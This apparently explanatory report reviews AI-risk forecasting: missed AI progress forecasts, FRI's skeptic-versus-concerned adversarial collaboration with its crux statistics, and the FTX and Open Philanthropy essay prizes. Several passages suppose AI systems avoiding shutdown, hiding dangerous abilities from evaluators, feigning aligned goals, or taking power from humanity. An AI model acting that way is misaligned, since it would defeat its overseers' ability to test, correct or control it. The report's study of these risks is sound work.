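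The next large batch of questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%.

### What forecasters missed after 2022

Forecasters have continued to underestimate AI. In November 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute introduced the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which repeatedly collects forecasts of AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, a writer who joined the panel, compared its forecasts and several others with 18 months of results.

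Todd found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it less, while the leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. Someone who expected the leaders' six-month predictions to come true in six to 18 months would have done well.

Todd expected faster AI progress than most people did, but he still underestimated it. He predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It scored 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Most forecasters thought that by the end of 2026 AI systems would have an 80% chance of completing tasks that take a person three hours, and AI reached that level in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but they had reached $100 billion by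 July.

AI researchers made the largest error. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 of them, the median estimate was that AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem. Todd had put the chance of such a result by the end of 2027 at 7%.

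Todd's review is informal, and many of its measures rise together, so a long list of missed forecasts may reflect one underlying mistake. Todd thinks the mistake was failing to recognise that progress had sped up in 2024 and would continue at the faster rate. Other forecasters noticed the faster progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey in which the median respondent expected a FrontierMath score of 40% at the end of 2025, and the actual score was 40.7%. Respondents were also about right on a test of AI research skills. Their biggest error was on a cybersecurity test, where they expected 62% and AI scored 82%.

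Forecasters have done better at predicting AI's effects on society. Todd and most others expected no large effects on employment or economic output by late 2026, and there have been none. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, finds the reverse pattern in *What 2026 Looks Like*, an earlier set of predictions about AI. Its technical predictions mostly came true, while those about politics, geopolitics and culture mostly did not. Nardo's explanation is that the forecasters who did well took steep trends in AI seriously even when the resulting predictions sounded like science fiction, and that many such methods do not work for politics.

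In July 2026, FRI found that AI systems had probably matched skilled human forecasters on its own test, ForecastBench (de Neufville 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*). Hiring a team of superforecasters used to cost thousands of dollars and take weeks (Alexander 2026, *The AI Forecasting Agenda*). A foundation can now get an independent forecast of similar quality on ordinary questions much more cheaply.

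After talking to people at FRI, Alexander thinks the open problem is how quickly this skill declines on less ordinary questions. He mentions conditional forecasts, which estimate how one event would change the chance of another. Funders of AI safety need many such forecasts, such as how much a new regulation would lower the chance of a catastrophe. An AI system's record on elections is no better proof of skill at conditional forecasts than a superforecaster's record is.

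### Persuasion and correction

A funder that pays skeptics wants its beliefs to become more accurate, not necessarily more skeptical. People can move towards the other side's view without getting closer to the truth, and the XPT offers a rare chance to see how this can happen.

If the superforecasters had completely persuaded the experts about the Mathematical Olympiad in 2022, the experts' forecast that AI would reach gold level would have fallen from 8.6% to 2.3%. AI did reach gold level, so their score under the squared penalty described earlier would have worsened from 0.84 to 0.95, even though anyone who judged the tournament by how far opponents converged would have called it a success. Deferring in the same way on the price of hydrogen would have improved the experts' forecast, but in 2022 neither group could tell whether deferring would help or hurt on either question.

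On the questions about AI progress that FRI has been able to score, a funder that moved from the experts' view to the superforecasters' would have become less accurate. This complicates the case for using superforecasters as a check on AI funders. A foundation that lowers its estimate of risk has not necessarily corrected a bias. The clearest movement in the tournament was towards the skeptical side, with the experts' median estimate of the probability of extinction falling from 6% to 3%, and nobody can say yet whether that change made their forecast more accurate.

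The experts' smaller errors on benchmarks also don't show that they are right about extinction. Suppose, with invented figures, that a skeptic in 2022 gave advanced AI an 80% chance of arriving by 2100 and a 0.5% chance of causing extinction if it did. Multiplying these gives 0.4%, close to the superforecasters' median. If the skeptic then sees how fast AI has progressed and becomes certain that it will arrive, the estimate rises only to 0.5%. To reach the experts' 3%, the skeptic would also have to believe that advanced AI is six times as dangerous as they thought in 2022.

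Rapid progress could be a reason to believe that too. If powerful systems arrive decades early, researchers have less time to make them safe and governments have less time to regulate them. A skeptic who had counted on slow progress to leave enough time for both should become noticeably more worried. A skeptic who expected companies to keep control of their systems at any speed has learned much less. Nardo's point about politics is a reason not to trust anyone's forecasts of how governments will respond.

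The superforecasters' errors therefore bear on the dispute over risk only so far as their low risk estimates depended on expecting slow AI progress. Participants' written arguments show that this was one of their reasons, alongside confidence in regulation and in AI safety work. FRI could not separate these reasons by scoring the benchmark forecasts. It would have needed short-run questions on which the most and least worried participants clearly disagreed, and it had found hardly any.

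## The 2023 collaboration between AI risk skeptics and concerned experts

In April and May 2023, FRI asked people from both sides of the dispute to look for such questions themselves. In this adversarial collaboration, 11 skeptics and 11 concerned participants argued for eight weeks. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports the results.

In the XPT, the skeptics had all put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% and explained their forecasts well. Nine were superforecasters and two were experts in a relevant field. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and well-informed generalists whom staff of Open Philanthropy, the project's funder, had recommended or approved. FRI expected them to put the risk above 10%.

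The central question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. FRI defined this as either human extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, the population stayed below one million or the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year, about a hundredth of its current size.

### Eight weeks of argument

Participants debated on an online forum, where moderators started discussions and stepped in when people became combative. Every two weeks each participant also had a video call with someone from the other camp. The pair had to summarise each other's views before looking for cruxes together. FRI staff moderated about 35 of these hour-long calls.

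The skeptics had extra preparation. They read Karnofsky's series of essays on why this might be the most important century in history, and most of them questioned visiting experts on AI risk. FRI paid everyone for up to ten hours a week. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the median concerned participant.

Participants and staff came up with about 250 possible cruxes. FRI turned the most promising into 33 quick questions, which took participants about ten minutes each, and four in-depth ones, which took about an hour each. For every crux, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely an AI catastrophe would be if it happened. FRI then calculated the probability of catastrophe that their forecasts implied if the event did not happen.

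### How far each camp moved

| | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned participants | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |

The skeptics' median forecast rose slightly while their mean fell. With 11 people in a group, the median is one person's answer, and the final median of 0.12% came from someone who had started at 0.1%. Five skeptics raised their forecasts, four lowered them, one made no change and one corrected a typing error. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them.

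Three of those six gave policy responses as their reason. GPT-4 had just come out, and regulators and the public were starting to take AI risk seriously. The participant with the largest drop, from 60% to 30%, mentioned a public statement by leading figures in the field. These people might have changed their forecasts just as much if they had only followed the news. But one of the three had also been thinking harder about regulation, which the original estimate had mostly left out, and the project may have prompted that.

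Of the other three, one found that the record of humans driving related species to extinction was less bleak than expected. Another said the discussions had made it seem more plausible that AI could take over without killing everyone, and the third gave no reason.

Some skeptics also changed their forecasts in response to arguments, though the changes did not always last. One raised a forecast after discussing whether AI systems would tend to seek power, then cut it below its original level because regulation seemed likely to slow AI down. Another cut a forecast sharply, then doubled it because most people's were higher, citing the "wisdom of the crowds", but it still ended at a fifth of its original level.

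### Whether the camps misunderstood each other

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the disagreement. The camps might have misunderstood each other, expected different things to happen by 2030, expected different things in the longer run, or disagreed about matters beyond AI.

The evidence that the two camps understood each other comes mainly from a final survey that asked participants for the three best arguments on each side. Both camps described the skeptics' case in much the same way. They mentioned that extinction would take many separate steps, that killing everybody is hard, and that the arguments for AI risk are mostly theoretical. Their descriptions of the concerned experts' case also largely matched, and included the difficulty of giving AI safe goals and the commercial pressure to be careless.

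Alex Lawsen, who took part in the project, pointed out in the comments on *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* (Jhrosenberg, AvitalM and colleagues, 2024) that the skeptics' version of the concerned group's list of arguments left out the first one, that human survival also requires many things to go right. Some participants in both camps also felt that the other side had misunderstood them.

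Rosenberg and colleagues call their evidence against this explanation "moderate" in their summary and "strong" in their conclusion. "Moderate" seems more accurate, because people can repeat an argument correctly without seeing why anyone finds it convincing.

### Measuring what a crux is worth to one person

To test the second explanation, FRI needed to know how much the answers to its questions would matter. A shocking event makes a poor crux if it almost certainly won't happen. Value of information (VOI) therefore measures how much someone expects to learn from the answer, taking into account how likely each answer is. If U is the catastrophe and C is the crux event, the formula is:

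VOI = P(C) × KL[P(U|C) ‖ P(U)] + P(not C) × KL[P(U|not C) ‖ P(U)]

P(U|C) is the person's credence in the catastrophe if the crux event happens. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far a new credence *p* is from an old one *q*:

KL[*p* ‖ *q*] = *p* log(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) log((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*))

The result is how much someone expects the score to improve when the new forecast replaces the old one, where a forecast's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. All logarithms are to base 10.

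For example, a concerned participant might start at 25% and then learn whether a reassuring event with a 20% chance of happening has occurred. Their credence would fall to 6.2% if it had and rise to 29.7% if it hadn't, which averages to the original 25% (0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7%). The divergence is about 0.0536 in the first case and 0.0025 in the second, so the VOI is 0.2 × 0.0536 + 0.8 × 0.0025, or about 0.013.

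The most informative question possible would reveal whether AI causes a catastrophe, and its VOI would be about 0.244 for someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 25%. The reassuring event's VOI is about 5% of that. The median concerned participant could expect roughly the same percentage from the best crux FRI found for them personally. The figure for the median skeptic was 9.5%, but skeptics had much less uncertainty to resolve.

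### Why a skeptic should expect to stay a skeptic

The averaging rule limits how much people can expect to change their minds. Someone at 0.1% cannot consistently expect more than a 10% chance of later going above 1%. If the chance were 11%, the average would be above 0.11% (0.11 × 1%) even if the person's credence fell to zero in every other case. By the same reasoning, their chance of ever reaching the concerned group's 20% is at most 0.5%.

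People who start at 25% could change their estimates much more. They could, without contradiction, expect a 75% chance of falling to 1%, as long as they would rise to 97% in the remaining cases.

One skeptic discovered the rule during the project. This participant started with a forecast of 0.000001% and estimated a 50% chance that events over the next seven years would change it, almost certainly upwards. The participant then realised that this probably meant the forecast was already too low, and raised it tenfold. Later, the participant raised it tenfold again with "frankly very little in the way of logic".

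Even an open-minded skeptic who put the risk at 0.1% should therefore have predicted that two months of discussion would probably not change their estimate much. So the small movement in the skeptics' median is not good evidence that they were stubborn, or that they were right, since an overconfident person with the same estimate would also expect to keep it.

### Why the best shared crux closes so little of the gap

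Value of discrimination (VOD) measures how much the answer to a question should narrow or widen the gap between two people. FRI first measured the disagreement D between credences *a* and *b* by adding the divergences in both directions, D = KL[*a* ‖ *b*] + KL[*b* ‖ *a*]. It then compared the present disagreement with the average disagreement once the answer is known:

VOD = D now − [*w* × D if C + (1 − *w*) × D if not C]

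Here *w* is the pair's combined estimate of the crux event's probability. To calculate it, FRI multiplied the two people's odds, took the square root (which gives the geometric mean) and converted the result back into a probability. A positive VOD means the two should end up closer together, and a negative one means they should end up further apart.

The best shared crux was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could plan how to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down in the real world. METR, then called ARC Evals, tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate the crux with two participants under the aliases Blake and Yael. When FRI ranked pairs by the share of their disagreement this question would remove, Blake and Yael were the median pair.

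| | Blake (skeptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current credence in catastrophe | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| If evaluators find these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| If they do not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

Blake gave the finding a 15% chance and Yael 31.5%, for a combined estimate of about 22%. Their disagreement D is now 0.493. It would rise to 0.696 if evaluators made the finding and fall to 0.401 if they did not. Weighted by the combined estimate, these average 0.466, a reduction of 5.35%. Rosenberg and colleagues translate this into a gap of 21.48 percentage points, but averaging the gaps in the table with the same weights gives about 21.7. On average, resolving the crux would therefore close roughly one point of the 22.7-point gap.

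The averaging rule explains why the effect is so small. Yael gives the finding a 31.5% chance, and weighted by that estimate, her two possible credences average to her current 22.9%. If Blake gave it the same chance, they should expect the gap between them to stay at about 22.7 points. The expected gap shrinks only because Blake thinks the finding is less likely, which puts more weight on the outcome that would reassure Yael.

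A crux would resolve most of a disagreement if two people disagreed about whether an event would happen but agreed on how likely catastrophe would be with or without it. In an invented example from Rosenberg and colleagues, Alice puts the risk of catastrophe at 1% and Bob at 40%. Both think catastrophe would be 90% likely if AI caused explosive economic growth by 2030, and less than 1% likely otherwise. They disagree only because Alice gives such growth a 1% chance and Bob gives it 44%, so finding out whether it happens would remove more than 99% of their disagreement. FRI found no real question that would remove nearly as much.

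The answers to some questions were expected to widen the disagreement between the two groups. One question was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would say by 2030 that their estimates of the risk had halved. Riley, a concerned participant, would have lowered a 30% risk estimate to 15% if they did and raised it to about 34% if they did not, while Claire, a skeptic, would not have updated either way. Claire also thought the researchers were very unlikely to change their minds, so the pair's combined forecast favored the outcome that would worry Riley more. The expected gap between their risk estimates therefore grew from 30 percentage points to about 33.

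### What the cruxes revealed

These are the median answers to a few of the questions. Each median is separate, so a row may not describe any one person's view.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance it happens | Concerned: risk if it does / does not | Skeptics: chance it happens | Skeptics: risk if it does / does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% | 1% / 0.1% |
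| Three of five alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 6% / 32.4% | 3% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| XPT superforecasters' median risk estimate reaches 5% | 30% | 28% / 16.7% | 5% | 1% / 0.02% |
| Two major powers fight a declared war for a year | 11.5% | 40% / 18.9% | 2% | 0.2% / 0.12% |
| AI solves one of a list of famous mathematics problems | 10% | 20% / 23.8% | 20% | 0.12% / 0.1% |
| US economy grows by at least 4% a year on average | 25% | 25% / 25% | 10% | 0.1% / 0.1% |

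For both camps, the most informative question about the years to 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. This can be reasonable, because if people whose judgement you trust become worried, they have probably seen something that would worry you too. The concerned participants would also have learned something from a change of mind among superforecasters, but the median skeptic would have learned nothing from one among alignment researchers. One skeptic said that those researchers "seem to think very differently to me".

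The other top cruxes hardly overlapped. Concerned participants wanted to know about progress in alignment, the attempt to make AI pursue the goals people intend, while skeptics wanted to know about lethal technologies and real cases of AI seeking power. Research that resolved one group's doubts would often not resolve the other's, so a funder hoping to persuade skeptics could easily spend its money on questions that only its allies care about.

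People in the same camp would also have changed their estimates in opposite directions after the same event. If evaluators found the dangerous abilities, a skeptic called Kim would have raised their estimate from 0.02% to 5%, and five concerned participants would have raised theirs by 5 to 20 percentage points. But Ume, who was also concerned, would have dropped from 60% to 3%, reasoning that a hostile AI clever enough to have these abilities would probably hide them, so one that displayed them in a test was probably safe.

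These conditional forecasts may not predict how people will react. One question concerned two disasters caused by AI, the second larger than the first. After ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant put the risk at 37% if this happened. When FRI asked again and allowed an hour, the median was 17%, which meant that the disasters would slightly lower the forecast instead of raising it. Concerned participants also often expected new AI policies to make little difference to their forecasts, yet three of them lowered their forecasts during the project because of policy responses.

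Overall, expectations about 2030 explained little of the disagreement. But FRI measured each crux separately, and several surprises together could change people's minds more than any one alone.

### The next thousand years

The third explanation, that the two camps had different long-term expectations, had more support. Both camps expected powerful AI by 2100, meaning AI that outperforms humans at the thinking involved in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. The skeptics gave this a 90% chance and the concerned participants 88%, but the two camps disagreed about what would happen afterward.

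FRI asked about a wider set of bad outcomes caused by AI, including extinction, the loss of at least half the world's population, and a fall in typical life satisfaction to below 4 out of 10.

| When one of these outcomes occurs | Concerned | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| Between 2100 and 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| Between 2200 and 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not in the next 1,000 years | 60% | 70% |

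The concerned participants gave a 40% chance of a very bad outcome within a thousand years, and the skeptics gave 30%. The two groups gave very different dates for when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, with a median of 2045 among concerned participants and 2450 among skeptics, three of whom answered "never". Some skeptics expected a few important tasks to keep needing humans for a long time, as has happened with self-driving cars. Others thought robots would lag behind software, or that people would choose not to use powerful AI widely.

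The two groups' totals were similar partly because of how FRI asked the question. Including milder harms and nine more centuries greatly raised the skeptics' figure, and two people can both say 30% while worrying about different things. Nobody has shown that they can forecast a thousand years ahead, either. Still, the answers suggest that many skeptics thought AI could become dangerous, but later than the concerned experts expected. A funder that accepted the skeptics' timeline would still have a reason to support AI safety, though a less urgent one.

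The concerned participants also thought a good outcome was more likely. They gave a 38% chance that by 2100 people would have powerful AI and typical life satisfaction above 8 out of 10, while the skeptics gave 13.5%. The concerned group expected AI to change the world drastically, for better or worse.

The participants still disagreed about which changes were warning signs. FRI asked everyone about a year of economic growth above 15% before 2070, which the median concerned participant thought 43% likely and the median skeptic 2%. Across both camps, ten people said such growth would make them more worried, eight said less worried, and four said it would make no difference. Vincent, a concerned participant, thought AI useful enough to produce such growth would have a lot in common with AI able to destroy the world. Stella, in the same camp, thought growth under human control would show that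 people had learned to control AI.

### Different starting points

The last explanation is that the camps reason differently about the future in general. A concerned participant, Teshi, described one such difference. Skeptics tend to list everything that must go wrong for humanity to die out and multiply the probabilities, while concerned people tend to do the same with everything that must go right for humanity to survive. With five independent steps, each with a 50% chance, the first method gives a 3% chance of extinction and the second a 3% chance of survival, and more facts about AI will not settle which method to use.

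The camps also chose different historical comparisons. Skeptics pointed out that large changes usually take a long time, while concerned participants pointed to the many large animals that died out after humans arrived. Skeptics also distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps, which concerned participants gave more weight.

Rosenberg and colleagues observed these differences in people's comments but did not measure them. David Mathers, a superforecaster who commented on the announcement, objected that we can't call this a difference in worldview until we know whether concerned people trust long arguments on other subjects too. If they trust such arguments only about AI, they may be making an exception for a favourite idea. Ted Sanders, one of the two domain experts among the skeptics, suggested that anyone who predicts a break with history has to offer a theory, while those who expect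 continuity can point to the past.

Mathers went further, arguing that if careful people with good forecasting records spend many hours on a long argument and remain unconvinced, its supporters should trust it less. Lawsen replied that FRI had chosen these superforecasters because they were skeptical, so their resistance is much weaker evidence than a random group's would be. Mathers answered that the broader group in the XPT had not changed its views much either. Lawsen also noted that several concerned participants had records on short-range questions at least as good as the superforecasters'.

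The skeptics' resistance to persuasion should slightly lower confidence in the argument for a high risk, but it cannot show that the risk is near 0.1%. The concerned participants' resistance is evidence too, because they had also spent weeks listening to capable opponents.

### Small numbers, unequal effort and a narrow definition

A study of 22 people can show that convergence is hard, but not how often a debate like this would fail. Rosenberg and colleagues tested their rankings of the questions by repeatedly drawing new samples of 11 from each camp. For the skeptics, the question of whether superforecasters would change their minds ranked above each of the other questions in about three-quarters of the samples, but the order of many lower-ranked questions was mostly due to chance. The study also had no comparison group, so the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) could not separate the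 effect of the discussions from that of the news. The starting forecasts were inconsistent too. According to FRI's *adversarial-collab*, which contains the project's data and code, the same person sometimes gave a different overall risk from one crux to the next.

The skeptics worked more than twice as long as the concerned participants and had assigned reading, and nobody gave the concerned participants a comparable course in the case against AI risk. This makes the exercise look more like a course for skeptics than a debate between equals. The imbalance strengthens the evidence that the skeptics' views did not rest on ignorance, but weakens the evidence about the concerned participants, who might have changed their views more if they had also spent 80 hours.

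The definition of catastrophe is a more serious problem. Ryan Greenblatt, commenting on the announcement, thought the definition covered only about a quarter of the existential catastrophes he expected from AI takeover. If AI systems permanently took power from humanity while the economy boomed and some humans stayed alive, FRI would not have counted that as a catastrophe.

Jhrosenberg and colleagues replied that they had tried broader definitions but could not make them precise enough, and that their concerned advisers had thought the one they used covered enough of the danger. They had also asked how likely AI was to kill more than 60% of humanity within five years. The median answers were 32% among concerned participants and 1% among skeptics, so a looser definition still left a large gap. But that definition also excludes takeovers that kill few people.

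The definition can also make the two camps seem to converge. The participant whose estimate fell from 65% to 55% had come to think AI was more likely to take over without making humans extinct. That change brought the camps closer on FRI's question, but a funder worried about losing control to AI would have little reason to be reassured.

A peer-reviewed version of the study appeared in *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025). The new title leads with belief change instead of the roots of the disagreement, which came first in the original report's title. The subtitle now refers to the "limits" of adversarial collaboration instead of its "potential and pitfalls". This emphasis suits the results, but peer review does not make up for the study's small sample.

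### Where the cruxes stand in late 2026

Most of the cruxes have deadlines around 2030. Many can come true early, but none can fail until its deadline passes. The question about superforecasters changing their minds depends on a survey that FRI would carry out in 2030.

One of the questions was whether AI would be responsible for solving one of a list of famous mathematics problems, including the Millennium Prize problems. In substance, this has already happened, with OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution. By the medians given in 2023, it should hardly change either group's forecast. The skeptics would be at 0.12% instead of 0.10%, and the concerned participants at 20% instead of 23.8%. The skeptics had thought such a solution more likely than the concerned participants did.

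Another question was whether AI would forecast more accurately than a team of ten superforecasters in 2030. That may be close, since FRI has already found that AI systems probably match skilled human forecasters on its own test. The skeptics said a yes would double their estimate, but only from 0.1% to 0.2%. Very fast progress in AI can therefore leave the two groups disagreeing about as much as before.

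The question about copying, resources and shutdown would matter more, but some participants had already thought of reasons to discount a positive answer. Eve, a skeptic, said that safety organisations had "powerful incentives" to reach that answer. Another skeptic, James, pointed out that a model might only barely have all three abilities, and that people would probably respond by strengthening their safeguards. If evaluators report such a finding by the end of 2030, onlookers can check whether the skeptics move to 1%, the median estimate they said in 2023 they would then hold.

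## Whether prizes and reviews changed AI funders' views

The FTX Future Fund was already spending tens of millions of dollars on AI when it announced its prize in September 2022. Beckstead and colleagues thought it really possible that "all of this AI stuff is a misguided sideshow", or that the fund should focus on AI even more. A better answer could redirect hundreds of millions of dollars, so they published the credences they wanted people to challenge and how far an entry had to move each one to win.

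### A price for changing one person's mind

| Claim | Starting credence | $500,000 for moving it to | $1.5 million for moving it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is developed by 2043 | 20% | 10% or 45% | below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI is developed by 2100 | 60% | 30% | no prize |
| If AGI is developed by 2070, humanity goes extinct or loses most of its potential because it loses control of AGI | 15% | 7% or 35% | below 3% or above 75% |

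AGI here meant AI that could do any human job for $25 an hour or less. The starting credences were Nick Beckstead's own, and other team members may have disagreed.

The terms were easier for skeptics to meet than for people who thought the fund was too relaxed. Moving Beckstead from a credence of 15% (odds of 3 to 17) to below 3% required evidence about 5.7 times as likely if AGI is safe as if it is not, while moving him above 75% required evidence 17 times as likely if AGI is unsafe as if it is safe. For the $500,000 thresholds, the two ratios were closer to each other, at about 2.3 and 3.1.

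Published thresholds let outsiders check whether a funder has changed its mind. If the fund had paid $1.5 million for a skeptical essay on the last question, readers would have known that Beckstead's credence had fallen from 15% to below 3%. If it had paid none of the large prizes, they could have inferred that his credence was still between 7% and 35%, or that he was refusing to admit a change. A funder that publishes no starting figure can call any essay thought-provoking without outsiders being able to tell whether its beliefs changed.

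The check was imperfect because Beckstead would have reported his own final credence. The fund did not plan to read every entry and said it could not explain individual decisions. But a panel of superforecasters would have independently reviewed some of the most popular entries. If the panel had thought an entry deserved one of the large prizes and the fund had not awarded it, the fund would have paid the entrant at least $200,000. The public would then have seen which arguments persuaded the outside panel but not the fund.

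Some possible entrants asked why earlier criticism had failed. The commenter nostalgebraist pointed out that Open Philanthropy had already commissioned expert reviews of the reports behind its AI views, and that Karnofsky believed his central thesis more strongly afterwards. Yet one reviewer, the economist Dietrich Vollrath, had put the probability of explosive economic growth at "Like 0% low". Tom Davidson, whose reports were among those reviewed, answered that he had responded to each review in writing and that the reviews were more favourable than the quotations suggested. He also noted that several reviewers criticised the precision of his estimates without calling them too high. His point about those reviewers is fair, but two of the growth economists thought his probability was much too high, and he still disagreed with them.

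Other commenters thought three months was too short to develop a new argument, or said they could not write a persuasive entry without knowing which points Beckstead's views depended on. FTX collapsed before the deadline, so these worries were never tested. Beckstead advised entrants to save their work for Open Philanthropy's contest.

### The contest that replaced it

Open Philanthropy's contest accepted anything published since 23 September 2022, the day the Future Fund announced its prize. Its top prizes were $50,000, a thirtieth of the Future Fund's largest, and it set no thresholds. Open Philanthropy published only the range of its judges' credences, so one judge's view could have changed a lot without affecting the published figures. For example, if a judge's credence in catastrophe had fallen from 30% to 10%, the panel's range would still have been about 5% to 50%.

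According to Open Philanthropy's *AI Worldviews Contest Official Rules* (2023), the judges would choose at least 24 finalists and score each essay, mainly on how much it changed their beliefs. The highest total scores would win, so an essay could take first prize after changing the judges' beliefs only a little, as long as the others changed them less.

People submitted 135 entries, and Schukraft announced six winners.

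| Prize | Winner | Main claim |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow | Financial markets do not expect transformative AI, safe or unsafe, within 30 years |
| $50,000 | Quintin Pope | Human evolution is no evidence for a "sharp left turn", in which AI's abilities suddenly outrun its alignment |
| $37,500 | David Wheaton | AI that pretends to share its developers' goals is less than 1% likely by default |
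| $37,500 | Zach Freitas-Groff | Comparable classes of past events can supply starting estimates for AI catastrophe and takeover |
| $25,000 | Michael Cohen | AI that learns by imitation is probably not an existential threat |
| $25,000 | Alex Bates | Forecasts of AI risk should allow for uncertainty in the numbers that go into them |

Schukraft said the judges sometimes liked an essay because it argued clearly for a conclusion they rejected, which made the disagreement easier to discuss.

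### The argument from interest rates

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish start from a standard equation in economics:

r = ρ + σg

Here r is the real interest rate (the rate after inflation), ρ is how heavily people discount the future, including the chance that they will be dead, g is expected economic growth, and σ is how much people want to spread their spending evenly over time. People have little reason to save now if they expect to be much richer soon or to die soon. When people save less, borrowers have to pay higher interest. Real interest rates should therefore rise if investors expect powerful AI either to make everyone rich or to kill everyone.

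With ρ at 1% and σ at 1, growth of 2% a year gives a real interest rate of 3%. If everyone were certain that AI would raise growth to 30%, the rate would be 31%. At the end of 2022, the real rate on 30-year US government bonds was 1.6%.

Investors are not certain, so Chow and colleagues built a model in which transformative AI has some chance of arriving each year. When it does, there is a 15% chance that everyone dies (a figure they took from the Future Fund) and an 85% chance that growth jumps to 30%. Until it arrives, the economy keeps growing at 1.8%. The table shows the 30-year rate the model predicts for different beliefs about when transformative AI will arrive.

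| Chance of transformative AI by 2043 | Predicted 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| Zero | 2.8% |
| 10% | 3.3% |
| 20% | 3.9% |
| 45% | 5.9% |

The chance that AI is dangerous hardly affects the predicted rate. Raising that chance from 0% to 100% moves the rate only from 5.8% to 6.3% on the shortest of these timelines. The essay therefore challenged the judges' views about when AGI would arrive and barely addressed whether it would be safe.

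Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI is probably decades away or the market is badly wrong. If the market is wrong, a funder could borrow cheaply to spend more on AI safety now, and investors could make a fortune by betting that interest rates will rise. If rates rose by three percentage points, privately held US government bonds, then worth about $17 trillion, would lose roughly 12% of their value, or $2 trillion.

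The argument should have troubled a judge who put the chance of transformative AI at 45% much more than one who put it at 10%. Even when that chance is set to zero, the model's interest rate is 1.2 percentage points above the actual rate. Chow and colleagues say this gap is a known weakness of such simple models, and that the difference AI makes to the rate is more informative than its level. But nobody can observe what rates would have been if investors had never heard of AI. For a judge at 10%, AI should add only half a point, which is hard to detect when the model's error is more than twice that size.

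The main rebuttal is that investors who foresee transformative AI may not be able to profit from betting on interest rates. Their bet pays off only if rates rise while money is still useful, which requires ordinary savers to notice what is coming and start spending. If AI kills everyone or makes everyone rich before that happens, the winnings are worthless. Investors who see this will not make the bet, so interest rates will not reflect what they know.

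Chow and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They replied that the market would have no chance to correct itself only if AI took over extremely suddenly, and that people could gain from borrowing even then. Someone who expects a 50% chance of extinction next year and can borrow $10 at zero interest should expect to repay only $5. But a few well-informed people cannot borrow and spend enough to move rates across the world economy; tens of millions of savers would have to change their behaviour. On this view, interest rates reflect what the average saver believes, and most people already knew in 2023 that the average saver was not expecting AGI. The rebuttal does not defeat the essay, because large investors who expected others to catch on in time could still bet, but it does give a judge a reasonable basis for having changed their view only a little.

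Later evidence has made interest rates even harder to interpret. By March 2026 the 30-year real rate had reached 2.75%, the highest in 20 to 25 years. The rise was about as large as the model predicts if investors go from ignoring transformative AI to giving it a 20% chance of arriving by 2043. But in Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin attributes the rise mainly to monetary policy and the fight against inflation, and thinks the rate is still far below what it would be if markets believed what people in San Francisco believe about AI.

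*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) looked at bond yields around 30 major AI releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields fell, by more than a tenth of a percentage point for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which forecasters expected AGI sooner. Yields should have risen if investors took each release as a sign that explosive growth or extinction was closer. Investors seem to respond to AI progress, but in the opposite direction from what the winning essay predicts.

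Caleb Maresca, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), offers a possible explanation. In his model, investors differ from one another, and the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero even as growth rises from 2% to 11%. Andrews and Farboodi describe how this might happen. If the gains go to people who own risky assets, the households whose saving sets the price of safe bonds may expect to be worse off and so save more. Andrews and Farboodi could not tell which explanation was right. If Maresca's is, low interest rates in 2023 were weak evidence of when AI would arrive, and a judge who moved a long way towards the essay's longer timelines would have been persuaded by a mistaken argument.

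### What happened after the prizes

When a reader asked how far the contest had changed Open Philanthropy's views, Schukraft replied that the winning entries had not collectively moved even the judges' views "a ton". He added that the contest had sought the best challenges to those views, so it was no surprise that the winners were more skeptical than the judges.

Another reader reminded Schukraft that the contest's announcement had listed ways an essay could inform a judge, such as changing an estimate or identifying a crux, and asked whether any entry had done so and how. The announcement of the winners did not include the essays' scores or any judge's credence before and after reading them. "Not a ton" could mean that several judges changed their estimates by a few percentage points or that none changed theirs at all.

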